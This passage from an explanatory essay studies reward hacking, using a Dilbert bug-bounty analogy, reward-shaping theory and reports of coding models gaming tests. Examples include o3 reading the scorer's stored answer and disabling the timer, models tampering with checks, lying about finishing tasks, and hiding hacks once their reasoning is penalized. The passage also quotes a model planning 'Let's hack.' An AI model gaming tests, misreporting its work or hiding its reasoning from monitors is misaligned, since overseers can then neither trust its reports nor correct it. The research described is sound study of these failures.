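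F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. If γ is 1, a later reward is worth as much as one now, and the extra reward is the change in the score. The bicycle gains reward as it approaches the goal and loses the same amount as it moves back away, so a full circle adds nothing to its total.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding bonuses of this form never changes which behavior is best, whatever the original task. They also proved that a bonus of any other form makes the wrong behavior earn the most reward in at least one task.

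The formula also works in Wally's case. Let γ be 1 and let Φ be −10 times the number of bugs in the program. With 500 bugs, Φ is −5,000.

- Wally writes a bug. The score falls to −5,010, and he owes the boss $10.
- He fixes it. The score returns to −5,000, and he gets $10.
- The loop has earned him nothing.
- If he fixes 20 of the original bugs instead, the score rises to −4,800 and he earns $200, as he would have under the boss's own plan.

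Even when the discount factor γ is below 1, writing a bug and then fixing it earns Wally exactly what he would have earned by doing nothing for the same two steps.

The boss can't use this formula because he doesn't know how many bugs the program contains, only which ones people have reported. If he calculates Φ from the reported bugs, Wally can earn $10 by marking a bug as fixed without fixing it, and he loses $10 whenever somebody reports a new one. Wally could then make money by hiding bugs instead of writing them, and hiding bugs is what Joel Spolsky expected fines to cause.

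*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, a 2022 paper by Joar Skalse and colleagues, formally defines this kind of weakness in a reward. A proxy is hackable if a system can change its behavior to raise its score on the proxy while lowering its score on the true goal. Suppose Wally could either fix 20 old bugs for $200 or write and fix 30 new ones for $300. Switching from the first to the second earns him more money but leaves the 20 old bugs in the program, so the bonus is hackable. Because the definition concerns what is possible, the bonus would be hackable even if no programmer ever exploited it.

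Very few proxies pass this test. Skalse and colleagues proved that if a system can choose any behavior, including acting partly at random, a proxy is safe only if it ranks all behaviors in the same order as the true goal or gives every behavior the same score. Safe proxies are easier to find when the system has fewer options. Similarly, bug bounties for outsiders are safer because most outsiders can't add bugs.

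### Coding models go after the tests

Companies now use reinforcement learning to train language models to write and repair software. In a typical exercise, the model gets a program with a bug and earns a reward if the program passes a set of tests after the model has worked on it. It gets nothing extra for each fix, so planting bugs would only make more work for it. But it can gain a great deal by passing the tests without repairing the program, which makes its position closer to that of the robot that could close its eyes.

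*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a test in which METR, an evaluation group, asked OpenAI's model o3 to write fast code for a graphics chip. The scoring system had already calculated the right answer for comparison. o3's code searched the running program for that answer and returned it. The code also disabled a step that the timer relied on, so it appeared almost infinitely fast.

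METR found reward hacking in 0.7 percent of runs by an early version of o3 on one large collection of tasks, but in every run on one task from another collection. METR suggested that the difference was partly because the model could see the whole scoring function in the second collection. Damon had the same advantage in the Defect Black Market, where a tester told him which tests his mistakes would fail.

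Government researchers found much lower rates of cheating. In November 2025, Hamin and Edelman of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, reported on a search of old test records. On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs for models to fix, models succeeded by looking up newer versions of the code in at least 0.1 percent of runs and by disabling checks in at least another 0.2 percent.

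The figures from 2026 are far higher. Rogero (2026) collected them in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI. In June the software company Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at a harder set of repairs, SWE-bench Pro. The auditor judged that in 63 percent of the successful repairs, the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. METR found that an earlier Claude model tried to cheat in about 80 percent of its attempts at one set of tasks. In July OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and tests, apparently to cheat on a test they were taking.

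The difference between 0.3 percent and 63 percent does not show that cheating on repairs rose over the seven months, because Hamin and Edelman counted confirmed cases as a share of all runs, while Cursor counted suspected cases as a share of successes, and they used different models and bugs. Rates also vary widely between models tested in the same way. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the security firm Gray Swan ran leading models through 25 scenarios and published the results in December. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked its reward 0.8 percent of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so 62.8 percent of the time.

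In the cases Rogero describes, models tamper with tests, look up answers or attack the scoring system. None of them plants a bug to earn a reward for fixing it, and no documented case of this has turned up elsewhere. Rogero also cites a study of real coding sessions by the research group Transluce, which found that models often lied about having completed a task.

The absence of planted bugs is probably due more to the reward rule than to the models' restraint. If a company trained a model on long projects in which the model wrote the code itself and was rewarded for each bug it fixed, the model would have Wally's incentive to plant bugs and then fix them.

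### A model rewarded for writing bugs

One training method deliberately rewards a model for writing bugs. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) had a single language model play two roles. In one, it inserts a bug into a real program and weakens the tests that would have caught it. In the other, it tries to fix the bug. The researchers wanted practice material because real bugs with reliable tests are scarce and people have to prepare them.

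The model might set itself easy problems. To discourage this, Wei and colleagues based the reward for inserting a bug on how often attempts to repair it succeeded, usually out of eight. If some attempts succeed and some fail, the reward is 1 minus 1.8 times the share that succeed.

| Result | Reward for inserting the bug |
|---|---|
| The bug fails the validity checks | −1 |
| No repairs succeed | −0.8 |
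| 1 of 8 succeeds | 0.775 |
| 4 of 8 succeed | 0.1 |
| 7 of 8 succeed | −0.575 |
| All 8 succeed | −0.8 |

Each repair attempt earns 1 if all the tests pass and −1 if they don't. Wally would write bugs he could fix in seconds, and under this rule he would lose money on them.

The rule also removes most of the gain from collusion. In the Defect Black Market, the tester and the programmer each earned $10 from the same bug. Under this rule, if a slightly easier bug lets five of the eight repairs succeed instead of four, the average reward for repairing rises by 0.25 and the reward for inserting falls by 0.225, so the two roles together gain only 0.025.

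Training raised the share of problems the model solved by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 points on SWE-bench Pro. The model also did better than a version trained on bug descriptions and tests prepared by people. But basing the reward on repair results added little, since the model did almost as well when Wei and colleagues simply rewarded every valid bug. The instructions mattered more. A model told only to introduce bugs tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as turning a 0 into a 1, and learned less from fixing them. It learned more when told to remove large pieces of code or undo past improvements.

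Wei and colleagues also worked out how a very capable model could cheat in the inserting role. With eight repair attempts per bug, the inserting role gets its highest reward when about one repair in five succeeds. The model could add code that makes the program fail at random four times in five, then scramble the rest of the program so that nobody could find the addition. The inserting role would keep getting its highest reward indefinitely, and the repairing role would learn nothing. Wei and colleagues present this as a theoretical risk, and recommend basing the bugs on varied real code and stopping the training before the model discovers such tricks.

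### Fewer confessions

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can read it to look for cheating. Developers might also penalize a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut. Google did this by accident in one training run, according to *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). By the end of the run, the model used hacking-related terms 61 percent less often, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

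Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent during the run. If the number of hacks rose by the same proportion, then for every 100 hacks at the start, of which the model mentioned 89, there were 126 at the end, of which it mentioned 80. Anyone counting only the mentioned hacks would have thought that cheating had declined slightly, when it had risen by about a quarter.

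This was a small run, and Google didn't use it for any released model. The penalty may not have caused the extra hacking, since this kind of training can encourage hacking without it. But the penalty probably did stop the model from mentioning the hacking, because in a similar run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning.

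METR warned in 2025 that punishing models for detected cheating could teach them to cheat less visibly. It suggested that developers who catch a model exploiting a loophole should close it instead of penalizing the model. For Dilbert's boss, that would mean changing the bonus without cutting Wally's pay.

### Does the model know what the boss wants?

Wally knows that the boss wants better software, sees that the bonus pays for something else, and has a plan before he writes any code. It would be misleading to say that the simulated bicycle rider cheated, because it did not know that anyone wanted it to reach a destination. It tried different movements, and the training made the ones that earned rewards more likely.

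Recent models are more like Wally. After o3 produced its plan for the graphics-chip task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, o3 reliably said that its hacks were what the user wanted, so it wasn't just giving the answer that such a question seems to invite, but its understanding of what users wanted was patchy. Because METR asked afterward, the answers don't prove that o3 had considered the user's wishes while it was planning.

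Other evidence suggests that models sometimes do consider them. Rogero reproduces reasoning that OpenAI models wrote during training, in which one plans to skip the real work and concludes, "Let's hack." On one task, o3 planned to hack in 16 of 20 runs, and in 16 of 20 again when METR added "Please do not cheat." It planned to hack in 19 of 20 when METR asked it to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended. The differences mean little with so few runs, but o3 clearly had the instruction and planned to hack anyway.

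The comparison is weaker when it comes to motive. Wally writes bugs because he wants a minivan, and he would stop if the boss canceled the bonus. METR points out that o3 received no reward for its scores on these tests. The most likely explanation is that cheating was rewarded during training and o3 kept doing it on similar tasks.

For some purposes, what the model understood doesn't matter. NIST, for example, counts any solution that defeats the purpose of the test as cheating. Similarly, the boss's software would be just as bad if Wally had written his bugs by accident.

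METR also gave its tasks to people and paid them more for better scores, which put them in much the same position as Dilbert's colleagues. METR knows of only one person who cheated the way the models did. People could also cheat in simpler ways, such as starting the clock late, but METR rarely saw this.
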